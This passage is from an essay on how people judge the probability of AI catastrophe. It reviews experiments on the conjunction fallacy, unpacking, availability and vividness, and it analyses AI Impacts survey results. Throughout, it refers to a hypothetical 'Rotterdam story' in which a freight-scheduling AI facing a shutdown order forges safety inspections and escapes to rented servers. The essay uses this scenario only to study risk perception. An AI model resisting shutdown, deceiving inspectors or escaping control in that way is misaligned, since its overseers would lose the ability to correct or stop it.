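Yudkowsky relied on the theory that people judge how likely two events are to happen together by averaging the probabilities of each. Averaging would explain his example from 1981, in which 68% of people thought President Reagan more likely to support unwed mothers and cut aid to local governments than to support unwed mothers. If someone gives the support a 10% chance and the cuts an 80% chance, the average is 45%, which is higher than the 10% for the support alone. But a problem about a college runner is harder to explain this way. In that problem, 48% of students ranked a fast second half-mile together with a sub-four-minute mile above each of those events on its own, and an average can't be higher than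 both of its parts.

Averaging also predicts that adding any likely detail, however dull, will make a conjunction seem more probable. *On the determinants of the conjunction fallacy* (Tentori, Crupi and Russo, 2013) tested this against the idea that people respond to confirmation. Evidence confirms a claim if it makes the claim more probable. Suppose 2% of people give music lessons, but 30% of people with violin degrees do, and 90% of both groups own an umbrella. A violin degree then confirms that someone gives lessons but not that they own an umbrella, even though they are more likely to own an umbrella than to give lessons.

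Participants read that O. has a degree in violin performance and chose which was most probable: that O. is an expert mountaineer, an expert mountaineer who gives music lessons, or an expert mountaineer who owns an umbrella. Of those who made the error of choosing a longer answer, 83% chose the one with music lessons. In another problem, M. was Swiss, and 79% of the errors were choices of the answer that added "can ski", while 21% were choices of the one that added "has a driving license", although people had judged the license more probable.

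The averaging theory predicts that the Rotterdam story would seem more likely if it included a sentence saying that it rained in the Netherlands that week. The confirmation theory predicts that the rain would make no difference, but that the escape to rented servers would make the story seem more likely because the shutdown order raises the chance of an escape. The experiments favor the confirmation theory here, but it isn't a complete explanation. In *Is the conjunction fallacy tied to probabilistic confirmation?* (2012), Jonah Schupbach tested an earlier version of the theory in three experiments and found that people tended not to make the error in some cases that met all its conditions.

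Another theory is that people reason correctly from noisy samples. When asked how likely an event is, they recall or imagine a number of cases and count those in which it happens, but they sometimes miscount. If the true probabilities of two statements are close, these random errors will often lead people to rank them in the wrong order. Fintan Costello proposed an account of this kind, which would explain the conjunction fallacy without assuming that people use a special rule to judge stories.

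Noise can also raise average estimates of rare events. Suppose an AI catastrophe has a 2% chance and a particular story about one has a 1% chance. Someone who misclassifies 5% of imagined cases will on average estimate 6.8% for the catastrophe and 5.9% for the story, which is the right order. But if the longer description is harder to check and leads to errors in 10% of cases, the estimate for the story rises to 10.8%, above the 6.8% for the catastrophe. The noise theory does not easily explain the violinist result, though. It predicts more errors for the umbrella, because almost every mountaineer owns one, so the two probabilities are very close.

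The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig doubted that most people were making a mistake about probability. In ordinary speech, "probable" can mean plausible or believable, and "and" can mean several things. Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party, for example, means people of either kind. If they are right, a reader who calls the Rotterdam story more probable may only mean that it is more coherent, and the difference in ratings should disappear when money is at stake.

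Tversky and Kahneman had tested this with a die that has four green faces and two red ones. Students could win $25 if the sequence they picked came up during 20 rolls. One sequence was red, green, red, red, red, and another was the same with an extra green at the start. Any rolls that contained the longer sequence also contained the shorter one, but 65% of the students who played for real money picked the longer one. People answered the flood and Poland questions with percentages, which are also hard to interpret as ratings of how coherent a story is.

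The theory that people respond to opportunities to learn has some experimental support. Maguire and colleagues, who deny that the conjunction rule applies to most everyday judgments, found a smaller effect when they reworded the standard scenarios so that the outcome could teach people nothing new, and when people could learn beforehand how the process in a scenario worked. Their theory implies that a story about an AI catastrophe should have a large effect, because the catastrophe would teach us a great deal and nobody can watch the process beforehand.

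### Counting people instead of estimating percentages

Asking for counts instead of percentages made the conjunction error much less common. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage both were over 55 and had had a heart attack. The second estimate was higher than the first for 65% of the students. When the questions instead asked how many of 100 surveyed men fit each description, the error rate fell to 25%. It fell to 11% when students first estimated how many of the 100 men were over 55.

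Even when the questions used percentages, asking for the number of men over 55 reduced the error rate from 65% to 31%. Tversky and Kahneman thought that counting leads people to picture one group inside another. Hertwig and Gigerenzer thought that asking how many people fit a description is less ambiguous than asking what is probable. Either way, the same student answered both questions and could compare the numbers.

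Asking for counts instead of probabilities did not prevent the conjunction fallacy when people saw only one version of the question. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel. They asked another group about seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter, a set that includes every seven-letter word ending in "ing". The median estimate was 13.4 for the "ing" words, which are much easier to think of, and 4.7 for the larger set.

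A survey designer could ask, "Out of 100 possible futures, in how many do people lose control of AI, and in how many does this happen after a system forges safety inspections?" This wording would probably help people who answer both parts, although possible futures are harder to picture as a group than men in a survey. The word estimates give little reason to expect it to help someone who has read only the Rotterdam story.

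### Listing the ways it could happen

Unpacking an event means describing it by listing particular ways it could happen, which is different from telling a story about one of them. For example, "a flood caused by an earthquake, a hurricane, a dam failure or anything else" describes the same event as "a flood", so it should get the same estimate. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that unpacking an event generally makes it seem more probable, because people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves.

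In their theory, a person weighs the evidence for a description H against the evidence for its alternative A. If s(H) is the support the person finds for H, then

judged P(H rather than A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A)).

Unpacking a hypothesis H can increase its support, s(H), by reminding people of cases they had missed or by drawing attention to cases they already had in mind. Suppose a reader finds 2 units of support for "an AI catastrophe will happen" and 8 for "it won't". The judged probability of catastrophe is 2/10, or 20%. If a list of routes to catastrophe raises its support to 3, the judged probability rises to 3/11, or 27%. If a list of ways things could go well then raises support for the other side to 12, the probability returns to 3/15, or 20%.

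Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory on doctors. At Tel Aviv University, 52 expert physicians read about a 67-year-old farmer who had just had a heart attack. Each physician estimated the chance of one outcome, and the averages were:

- 14% that he would die in the hospital
- 26% that he would leave the hospital but die within a year
- 55% that he would live for between one and ten years
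- 69% that he would live for more than ten years

Exactly one of these outcomes has to happen, so the figures should total 100%, but they total 164%. The doctors can't have gone over 100% because they were reminded of possibilities they had overlooked, since every doctor knows that patients may live for different lengths of time. The added detail also made the estimates less accurate, as all four were higher than the frequencies in the medical literature.

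When there were only two possible outcomes, their probabilities did not add up to more than 100%. Some medical students in Toronto gave the same patient a 78% chance of surviving his hospital stay, and others gave him a 21% chance of dying during it, for a total of 99%. This suggests that asking whether an AI catastrophe will happen should not inflate the estimate, but asking separately about five kinds of AI catastrophe probably would. Surveys of AI researchers have produced a similar pattern.

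In another of the team's tests, a longer list may have improved doctors' answers. Hospital doctors at Stanford read about a young woman with pain in her lower right abdomen. Some divided 100% among two diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50%. Others saw three more diagnoses, including appendicitis, and gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%. The estimate for gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, fell from 31% to 16%. A doctor who had forgotten appendicitis was right to change the estimate after seeing it listed. Naming one route to AI catastrophe while leaving the others under "something else" could make the named route look too important.

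Lists can also affect decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues gave two groups of medical students the same facts about a woman with a fever and headache, and told them that her symptoms had many possible causes. Of the students who heard only sinusitis mentioned, 20% would have ordered a brain scan, compared with 32% of those who also heard four more serious conditions mentioned.

### When a list lowers the estimate

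Unpacking an event into examples sometimes makes it seem less probable. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found that unpacking made no difference when the examples were typical and lowered the estimate when they were atypical. For instance, people thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from "a disease", although the two mean the same thing.

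Their explanation is that people who hear "a disease" think mainly of typical diseases. If the question mentions cirrhosis, they think of cirrhosis, perhaps instead of cancer or heart disease, and adding "any other disease" doesn't remind them of those. Unusual examples lower the estimate if they seem less likely than the ones they replace, but can raise it if they seem more likely.

*Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* (Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski, 2001) tested how adding an example to a question changes probability estimates. One question described Sarah, a cheerful eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals, and asked how likely it was that she hates some types of pets rather than loving all pets. Some people saw "tarantulas or some other types of pets" in the question, and others saw "horses or some other types of pets". Across seven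 questions of this kind, the average estimate was 56.2% without an example, 57.3% with a good example such as tarantulas, and 44.6% with a poor one such as horses. With so few questions, it is uncertain how far the result extends to other subjects.

They also had people memorize a list of words that included the poor example before answering the plain question. The average estimate was 55.0%, practically the same as without the list. An example apparently had to be part of the question to lower the estimate.

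A writer who wants people to take AI risk seriously could therefore lower their estimates of it by choosing an odd example. Many people may think of weapons or engineered diseases when asked about "a catastrophe caused by AI", but they may picture late deliveries when asked about "a catastrophe caused by a freight-scheduling system or any other AI". The Rotterdam story explains how the freight system becomes dangerous, which a short phrase in a survey can't do, but a reader who finds that explanation weak may still end up with a lower estimate than before.

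Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, found another reason why detail can backfire. In six studies, unpacking an event often made it seem less likely, especially when people could easily think of the details themselves. Longer descriptions are harder to take in, and people treated that difficulty as a sign that the event was unlikely. A reader who already knows the usual AI scenarios would gain no new ideas from a list of them but would still have to take it in.

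The choice of examples also affects probability estimates. In *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai asked some people how likely an Italian businessman was to visit "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague, or some other European city" in the next month, and asked others about "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki, or some other European city". Across four experiments with 1,115 people, lists of varied examples led to higher estimates than lists of similar ones. In the first experiment, the average estimate without examples fell between the two. A survey that mentioned three kinds of robot attack might therefore get a lower estimate for AI catastrophe than one that mentioned a robot attack, an engineered disease and a financial collapse, though these experiments did not include questions about AI.

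### Missing routes and totals above 100%

A list can also mislead by leaving things out. Engineers use fault trees to sort the ways a system can fail into branches. In *Fault trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed some people a full tree of reasons a car might fail to start, and others the same tree with several branches removed. The share of failures assigned to "other problems" should have risen by as much as the missing branches had received in the full tree. Among mechanics, it rose by only about half that amount, and non-mechanics did worse.

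Dividing one branch into two made that kind of failure seem more important. But adding detail to the whole tree had only small effects, smaller than support theory predicts. Whoever writes a list can therefore influence the answers by what they omit and how they divide the rest, even if every item is accurate.

Readers of Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's four survival stories may likewise hardly notice that a fifth story is missing. Even mechanics, who have seen plenty of cars that wouldn't start, accounted for only half of what was missing, and nobody has comparable experience of AI catastrophes.

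Imagining more scenarios fixes the omissions but can create a different error. In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes exercises in which experts worked through detailed scenarios for a country's future. One was about whether Quebec would leave Canada. When the experts split the broad possibilities into specific scenarios and judged each one, their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. Each scenario seemed reasonable while they were thinking about it, and they did not lower the probabilities of the others enough.

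Tetlock calls experts who draw on many ideas "foxes" and those who explain most things with one big idea "hedgehogs". Foxes usually made better forecasts, but the scenario exercises inflated their probability totals more than those of hedgehogs, probably because foxes were more willing to take each new story seriously. Hedgehogs tended to dismiss scenarios that did not fit their view.

For a later forecasting tournament, researchers taught volunteers to imagine new futures but warned them not to let the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes add up to more than 100%. Someone who separately estimates the probabilities of several AI scenarios can make the same check, provided the list includes the futures in which no catastrophe happens.

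## Experiments on recall, imagination and vividness

People may be wrong to find an event more likely when it becomes easier to recall or picture. Psychologists can't detect this error with the conjunction rule, so they have to ask about things they can count, or compare people who pictured an event with people who didn't.

In their 1973 paper on availability, Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether the letters K, L, N, R and V each appear more often as the first or third letter of English words. Words that start with R are easier to think of than words with R in third place, such as "park", and 105 people chose the first position for most of the letters. All five are more common in third place. However, only eight consonants are more common in third place than in first, so judging by ease of recall gives the right answer for most consonants. Peter Sedlmeier, Ralph Hertwig and Gerd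 Gigerenzer later tested a wider range of letters in German. People's estimates followed the true frequencies, with some pull toward the average, and ease of recall did not explain the errors.

Tversky and Kahneman's experiment with names is more convincing. People listened to a recording of 39 names, such as 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men. One group then tried to recall the names, and on average wrote down 12.3 of the very famous ones and 8.4 of the others. Another group said whether the list had more men or more women, and 80 of these 99 people wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names.

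At the end of the paper, Tversky and Kahneman suggested that when an event is so unusual that past cases seem irrelevant, people judge its probability by trying to think of a story that leads to it. If no reasonable story comes to mind, the event seems nearly impossible, but a single compelling story can make it seem probable. This part of the theory matters most for AI, but they had no experiment to support it. They only remarked that many readers must have found an accidental nuclear war more likely after seeing a film about one.

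### Causes of death in the news

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters which of two causes kills more Americans. Asthma killed about 20 times as many people as tornadoes, but 58% of the students chose tornadoes. Stroke killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose stroke.

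Other students estimated the number of deaths from each cause in a year, after learning that motor vehicle accidents kill about 50,000 people.

| Cause of death | Actual deaths per year | Average estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |

The estimates were too high for rare causes and too low for common ones. Availability might explain this, but so might a reluctance to move far from the number the students had just heard. A second group, who were told that electrocution kills 1,000 people, mostly gave lower estimates. That reluctance doesn't so easily explain why the average estimate for tornadoes was more than five times the estimate for lightning, which kills a similar number of people.

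Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that news coverage contributed to the students' errors in judging how common different causes of death were. On 184 days in 1975, their local paper reported 9.6 times as many homicides as suicides, although suicide was more common. Across 40 causes of death, the number of deaths reported in the paper had a correlation of only .33 with the true frequencies. After allowing for the general tendency to overestimate rare causes, the number of reported deaths had a correlation of .59 with the errors of one group of students and .56 with those of the other.

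Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic followed this up in 1979 with a study of two newspapers. The papers ran about three times as many articles on homicides as on all diseases, they reported in a passage quoted in *Charting Death*. By the death rates that Lichtenstein and colleagues used, diseases killed about 92 times as many people as homicides. According to Yudkowsky, the correlations between people's errors and the papers' selective reporting were .85 and .89. More recently, Media Bias Detector's *Death in the news* compared deaths from 14 risks with articles from several major US publishers between 1999 and 2020, and also found far more coverage of sensational risks than of chronic illness.

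These correlations show that people and newspapers exaggerate many of the same dangers, but not that the newspapers cause people's errors. Editors print what interests readers, so an existing fascination with tornadoes could explain both the articles and the estimates. Readers also hear about violent deaths from films and friends. Each data point is a cause of death, with the answers averaged over a group, so the correlation can't show whether people who read more newspapers make bigger mistakes. The same problems would apply to a finding that worry about AI rises with news coverage of AI, and a real advance in AI could also increase both.

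The findings on causes of death have also failed to replicate well. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalyzed the original estimates together with later ones from Germany and Switzerland. He sorted the causes into dramatic and undramatic, and ranked them by true frequency, by media coverage and by people's estimates. The media gave dramatic causes too much attention in all three countries, but people ranked them too high only in the American data. In the combined data, the results were about seven times more probable if drama made no difference to people's errors than if it did.

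People's estimates did follow the number of deaths they could recall among their own friends, relatives and acquaintances. Pachur concluded that people may discount examples from the media, even ones that come easily to mind, because they doubt those examples are representative. His method could miss some distortions, since someone who overestimates tornado deaths tenfold may still rank tornadoes correctly. He also studied only estimates of frequency, and media coverage may affect how worried people are without changing their estimates.

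Kitzmann and Mistele, in *The Availability Heuristic*, describe an experiment by Karyn Riddle, who assigned students to watch television programs that differed in how often and how vividly they showed violence. Students who saw the most vivid violence gave higher estimates of crime and of police immorality. So fiction can change people's estimates of real events, at least soon after they watch it.

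Pachur's result may not carry over to AI. People can correct for sensational news about homicide by thinking about how the people they know have died, but they have no such examples for an AI catastrophe. To correct for films and news about AI, they have to rely on an argument or on a general sense of how often world-ending catastrophes happen. People who don't use either have little besides films and news to judge by.

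### Imagining that something will happen

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Students who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than did students who imagined Ford winning. Some students also had to explain how the candidate they imagined winning had won, but this made no further difference. Explaining an event involves imagining it, so earlier experiments in which people explained hypothetical events may have worked mainly by getting them to imagine those events.

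Carroll's second experiment gave a weaker result. He asked 93 students to imagine that a champion college football team would have a good season or a bad one. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but it did not change their predictions of the team's record.

Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter published experiments in 1982 in which people imagined events happening to themselves. People who imagined being arrested for a crime, or winning a contest, came to think the event was more likely to happen to them. In another experiment, some homeowners heard about the benefits of cable television and others imagined enjoying them. About 47% of those who imagined the benefits later subscribed, compared with about 20% of those who heard about them. The cable experiment measured behavior, but subscribing depends on how much a person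 wants cable as well as on any estimate of probability.

The best evidence that participants weren't just taking a hint from the researchers comes from an experiment first published in 1985, which appears as a chapter by Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (2012), *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*. Students read about an invented illness that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some read about symptoms that were easy to picture, such as headaches and muscle aches, and others about symptoms that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver and a vague sense of disorientation. Compared with students who only read about the same symptoms, those who imagined having the easy ones thought they were more likely to catch the illness, while those who tried to imagine the hard ones thought they were less likely to. Asking people to imagine an event,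 such as Carter winning, may suggest that the researcher expects it to happen, but that hint should have raised both groups' estimates.

So a writer who asks people to imagine an AI catastrophe could lower their estimates if they try and fail. Most people can picture a robot with a gun more easily than a system copying itself to rented servers, or companies slowly handing over decisions until nobody can take them back. But the result depends on people trying to imagine the event themselves, so it may not apply to readers of the Rotterdam story, who get a lot of help from the author.

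*Effects of Risk-Focused and Recommendation-Focused Mental Imagery on Occupational Risk Communication* (Welbourne, Hartley and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment with 314 farmers at a state fair, who read safety advice about a small loading machine. In one version, a farm worker backs the machine over a wall and dies. The other version described the same accident happening to "you" and told the farmers to imagine it. Both versions were gruesome and gave the same facts, but the instruction to imagine the accident influenced how susceptible the farmers felt to having one. Imagining the safety precautions affected their attitudes toward taking them, rather than how susceptible they felt. Part of both effects seemed to come from how easily the farmers could form a picture. Because the imagined version also changed "he" to "you", the experiment can't separate the effect of imagining the accident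 from the effect of being addressed directly.

Imagining a danger can also make people's estimates more accurate. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* describes work during the Covid-19 pandemic by Alyssa Sinclair and colleagues, who found that people judged the risks better after an exercise that combined facts about infection with imagined consequences. The researchers could give people real infection risks along with the story. Nobody can supply a comparable figure for AI catastrophe, so a reader whose estimate rises after a story cannot check whether it has become more accurate.

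### Thinking of six examples or twelve

In the experiment with famous names, people found the famous names easier to recall and also recalled more of them. Either could have led them to overestimate how many there were. In 1991, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues separated these explanations by asking people to recall either 6 or 12 occasions on which they had behaved assertively. Most people can recall 6 easily but find it hard to recall 12. Those who recalled 12 had twice as many examples of their own assertiveness, but rated themselves as less assertive than those who recalled 6. People who had to recall 12 unassertive occasions even rated themselves as more assertive than people who had to recall 12 assertive ones.

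In another version, participants heard background music and learned that it might affect how easily they remembered things. They could then no longer infer anything about themselves from the difficulty, and the effect disappeared.

Evan Weingarten and Wesley Hutchinson combined 263 studies of this kind in a 2018 meta-analysis. On average, asking for a few examples rather than many had a medium-sized effect, but they estimated that it could be up to a third smaller after allowing for unpublished studies that found no effect. The feeling of ease accounted for only a third to a half of the effect. Another cause may be that the last few of 12 examples are worse than the first 6.

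For AI, this suggests that asking someone to think of two ways a catastrophe could happen might raise their estimate more than asking for ten. A person who gets stuck after the fourth may conclude that catastrophe is hard to bring about. That would usually be unjustified, since they may only be stuck because they know little about computer security or biology. The same prediction doesn't apply to someone who reads a list of ten ways, because they don't have to think of them. Such a list can still lower estimates for other reasons, as the experiments on unpacking showed.

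### Whether vivid messages persuade more

Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson's 1982 review, *Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect*, found that most studies showed no difference in persuasion between vivid and dull messages. The studies compared colorful language with plain language, text with and without pictures, and video with print. The main exception was that a single case history often influenced people more than statistics did. Taylor and Thompson doubted that vividness was the reason, because people tend to neglect statistics anyway.

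Nearly everyone still believes that vivid messages are more persuasive. In a later experiment, Rebecca Collins, Taylor and colleagues found that colorful messages didn't change people's own opinions more than plain ones did, but people expected them to be more persuasive to others. Vivid passages attract attention and seem interesting, so it is natural to suppose that they also persuade.

Vividness can even reduce persuasion. Kurt Frey and Alice Eagly found in 1993 that people who were not paying close attention remembered less of a vivid message than a plain one and found it less persuasive, apparently because the vivid details distracted them from the argument. When people had to pay attention, the two messages were equally memorable and persuasive. Later experiments by Stephen Smith and David Shaffer, and by Rosanna Guadagno and colleagues, found that vivid language increases persuasion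 when it describes the main point and can reduce it when it describes something else. A 2016 meta-analysis by Jérôme Blondé and Fabien Girandola found that vividness made messages more persuasive on average, a more favorable result than that of Taylor and Thompson's review.

The most vivid parts of the Rotterdam story are probably the Friday deadline and the escape to other servers, but the argument depends on the duller point that a system told to cut delays has a reason to avoid being switched off. If these later experiments are a guide, a writer should use the striking language for that point.

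Results from research on stories seem to conflict because the experiments compare stories with different alternatives. A 2016 meta-analysis by Kurt Braddock and James Dillard compared people who had received a story with people who hadn't. Stories moved people toward the views they contained, with average correlations of .17 for beliefs, .19 for attitudes and .17 for intentions. A correlation of .17 means that if we pick one person at random from each group, the one who received the story will hold the belief more strongly about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

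That effect is real but modest, and it doesn't show that a story works better than other evidence. Mike Allen and Raymond Preiss compared stories with statistics in 1997 and found statistics slightly more persuasive, with an average correlation of about .10. By the same measure, a person who saw statistics would be more persuaded than a person who saw a story about 56% of the time. In 2015, Simon Zebregs and colleagues combined studies of health messages and found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on intentions.

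In a 2020 meta-analysis, Traci Freling and colleagues found that statistics were generally more persuasive than anecdotes, but that anecdotes were more persuasive when people were emotionally involved, for example when a threat was severe or concerned their own health. This exception matters for AI because a catastrophe would be extremely severe, though many people don't feel that it concerns them personally.

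Most studies comparing stories with statistics measured agreement with a message, and few asked for a probability. They compared real statistics with stories that were usually about something that had happened to someone, or plausibly could have, such as an illness. Writers on AI catastrophe have no statistics on past catastrophes, so their alternative to a story is usually an abstract argument or an expert's guess. The advantage of statistics over stories therefore may not apply.

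### Disasters nobody has experienced

Availability can also make people underestimate a danger. The geographer Robert Kates, whom Tversky and Kahneman quote, studied people on flood plains in 1962 and concluded that they were "very much prisoners of their experience". Yudkowsky adds that people refuse flood insurance even when government subsidies make it cost far less than the expected damage.

The timing of flood insurance purchases is better evidence that people underestimate the risk than their refusal to buy is. People who refuse may be short of money, distrust insurers or expect the government to rescue them. The economist Justin Gallagher found in 2014 that the number of flood insurance policies in flooded US communities rose by about 9% the year after a flood, then fell back to its earlier level over roughly a decade. A flood may teach people something about the risk where they live,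 but that knowledge should not wear off. Kitzmann and Mistele describe the same pattern after earthquakes in California, where people buy insurance and tie down their boilers, then lose interest as the memory fades.

Gallagher also found that insurance purchases rose in places that had not flooded but shared television stations with places that had. The increase was about a third as large as in the flooded places. So news of a disaster can have some of the same effect as experiencing one, though the news in this case was about a real flood nearby.

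Protection against small disasters can make large ones worse. Yudkowsky cites 1978 work by Ian Burton, Kates and Gilbert White, according to which dams and levees make floods less frequent, so people take fewer precautions. When a flood gets through, it does so much more damage that the yearly average rises. If companies quickly fix every minor failure of their AI systems, people might likewise conclude from the lack of serious accidents that they can't happen.

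Experience can mislead people about rare events because a small sample often includes none. In 2004, Ralph Hertwig and colleagues asked people to choose between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who read a description of the options, 64% chose the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who had to learn about the options by drawing samples. Someone who draws seven times has a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of never seeing the large loss. Anyone who has used AI every day for years without a disaster has drawn many samples, but all of them came from systems too weak to take control of the world, so they are little evidence of what stronger systems would do.

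People know AI catastrophes only from films, so availability could raise or lower their estimates of the risk. The films should make a robot uprising easier to imagine, just as picturing Carter's victory made that outcome easier for the students to imagine. But the lack of any real case should make the danger feel remote, and people may deliberately discount what they know is fiction.

Thomas Lowe and colleagues questioned people in Britain before and after they saw *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), a disaster film in which the climate collapses within days. Afterward the viewers were more worried about climate change, but thought it less likely to cause extreme events. Perhaps the film was so exaggerated that it made climate disaster seem far-fetched. The study covered only one film, and viewers had years of scientific reports to compare it with. But it shows that fear and estimated probability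 can move in opposite directions, so a survey that measures only how worried people are about AI may give the wrong impression of how likely they think a catastrophe is.

I suspect that films cause Bostrom's good-story bias, in favor of robot uprisings, but have a small or negative effect on the total estimate of AI risk among people who have never heard a serious argument. Tversky and Kahneman suggested another reason the total might be too low. Chess players find it easier to think of their own plans than their opponent's, so they tend to credit the opponent with less initiative and imagination. Someone who pictures an AI system out of control may plan the human response in detail and forget that the system would be planning too.

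### Explaining a different outcome

Warning people about availability doesn't seem to help. Lichtenstein and colleagues told 30 students that causes of death that are easy to imagine, or often in the news, tend to seem more common than they are, and asked them not to let this affect their answers. They did no better than students who got no warning. In a second attempt, the researchers asked students to improve earlier answers that were badly wrong. Students who were also told about the likely biases moved closer to the truth 53.8% of the time, compared with 52.4% for the others. Similarly, people who know that films can distort their estimate of AI risk can't tell from that alone how large the distortion is, or even its direction.

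Asking people to explain a different outcome works better. In a 1991 review of experiments on explaining and imagining, Derek Koehler argued that both tasks get people to treat a possibility as true for a while. While they do, they frame the problem around it, interpret evidence to fit it and look for more evidence that supports it. When they stop, they don't fully return to their earlier view. Thinking about an alternative can break this pattern because it gives them another way to interpret the same evidence.

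In three experiments in 1995, Edward Hirt and Keith Markman asked some people to explain one hypothetical outcome of an event and others to explain two. Everyone then judged how likely the outcomes were. Explaining a second outcome reduced the bias toward the first if people found the second plausible, even if it wasn't the opposite of the first. Explaining an implausible second outcome did little to reduce the bias.

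Thinking of more alternatives doesn't always help, though. In 2002 experiments by Lawrence Sanna, Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker, asking people for many ways an event could have turned out differently increased hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that it was bound to happen. People found the task hard, and apparently took this as a sign that no other outcome had been likely.

After reading the Rotterdam story, a reader could explain how the engineers might have shut the system down on Friday as planned, and also how the company might have lost control in an entirely different way. The first explanation helps correct an estimate of the risk of catastrophe that the story has made too high, and the second helps correct the belief that catastrophe depends on forged inspections and a freight company. A reader who explains only successful shutdowns may become too confident that people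 will keep control.

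## Surveys that ask about the same AI catastrophe in different ways

None of the laboratory experiments on detail asked about AI. The nearest equivalent is a survey that AI Impacts, a research group, has sent to AI researchers four times since 2016. It randomly assigns respondents different versions of a question about human extinction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 results, from 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues. Each person estimated the probability that the possible cause named in their version would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power.

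| Cause in the question | People | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The question about AI advances covers every case in which people fail to control an advanced AI system and it wipes them out. It also covers other cases, such as a government using an obedient AI system to design a virus. By the conjunction rule, the question about control should have received lower answers, but it received higher ones. In 2022, the medians were also 5% for AI advances and 10% for control. No researcher contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version, like the students who estimated the chance of a flood.

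The medians make the difference look larger than it was. People tend to answer with round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median jumps from one to the other when about half of them answer 10% or more. The last column, from the journal version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, shows that the share answering 10% or more rose only from 47% to 51%, which was enough to double the median.

The means are a better guide. The standard error of a mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people, and it measures how far the mean is likely to vary by chance. The standard deviations were 23 and 26 percentage points, so the standard errors are 23/√1,321 ≈ 0.63 and 26/√661 ≈ 1.01. The standard error of the difference between the means is √(0.63² + 1.01²) ≈ 1.19, and the gap of 3.2 points is 2.7 times as large. If the wording had no effect, a gap this big would occur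 by chance about 0.7% of the time. In 2022 the gap was 4.8 points (15.7% against 20.5%), but only 149 and 162 people answered, and a gap that size would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so if the people who answered the question about control happened to be more worried to begin with, that would also be luck, and the calculation allows for it. A more serious complication is that the answers are skewed, with most people giving low numbers and a few giving very high ones. With groups this large, the means are still reliable enough for a rough test, but a few people can move them. If 4% of the researchers had answered 90% instead of 10%, that alone would account for the 3.2 points, so the typical researcher may not have reacted to the wording at all.

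Some of those who did react may have estimated the chance of extinction if people can't control AI, instead of the chance that both happen. Other researchers may not have thought of losing control until the question mentioned it. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. If the question reminded people of a real danger, the answers about AI advances in general were too low, and the higher figure is the better one.

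The time limit is a useful comparison because it also narrows the event. It lowered the mean by 1.8 points, as it should, although chance could easily explain a difference that small. A time limit doesn't suggest how people might die out, whereas "inability to control" gives a cause, and adding a cause raised estimates in Tversky and Kahneman's questions about Poland and oil. The idea that suggesting a cause raises estimates fits both results, but two comparisons can't establish it.

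AI Impacts' *FAQ* uses the conjunction rule to combine answers to different versions of the question. If some researchers give a 5% chance to a catastrophe within 100 years, and others give 5% to one from a more specific cause, then researchers as a group must give at least 5% to the overall risk. By the same logic, the 10% median for loss of control means that they should give at least 10% to the overall risk, but the researchers who were asked about the overall risk gave 5%.

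### Dividing up 100%

The survey contains a larger discrepancy than the one between the extinction questions. Every respondent also had to assume that machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then divide 100% among five long-run results, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2023 the mean for "extremely bad" was 9%. That category seems to include everything in the question about AI advances and extinction, and respondents had already assumed that the powerful machines would exist, so the mean should have been higher than the 16.2% for that question.

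Grace and colleagues describe the answers as mostly consistent, which is true of the medians, both 5%. The means may differ because dividing up 100% makes people reserve some of it for good outcomes. Without that constraint, the doctors who estimated a patient's chances gave probabilities that added up to more than 100%. But the five-way question got a mean of 14% in 2022, close to the 15.7% for the question about AI advances, so the format can't fully explain the difference. Between the two surveys, the mean for the five-way question fell by 5 points while answers to the direct questions barely changed, and nobody has explained why.

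### Automating every task and every job

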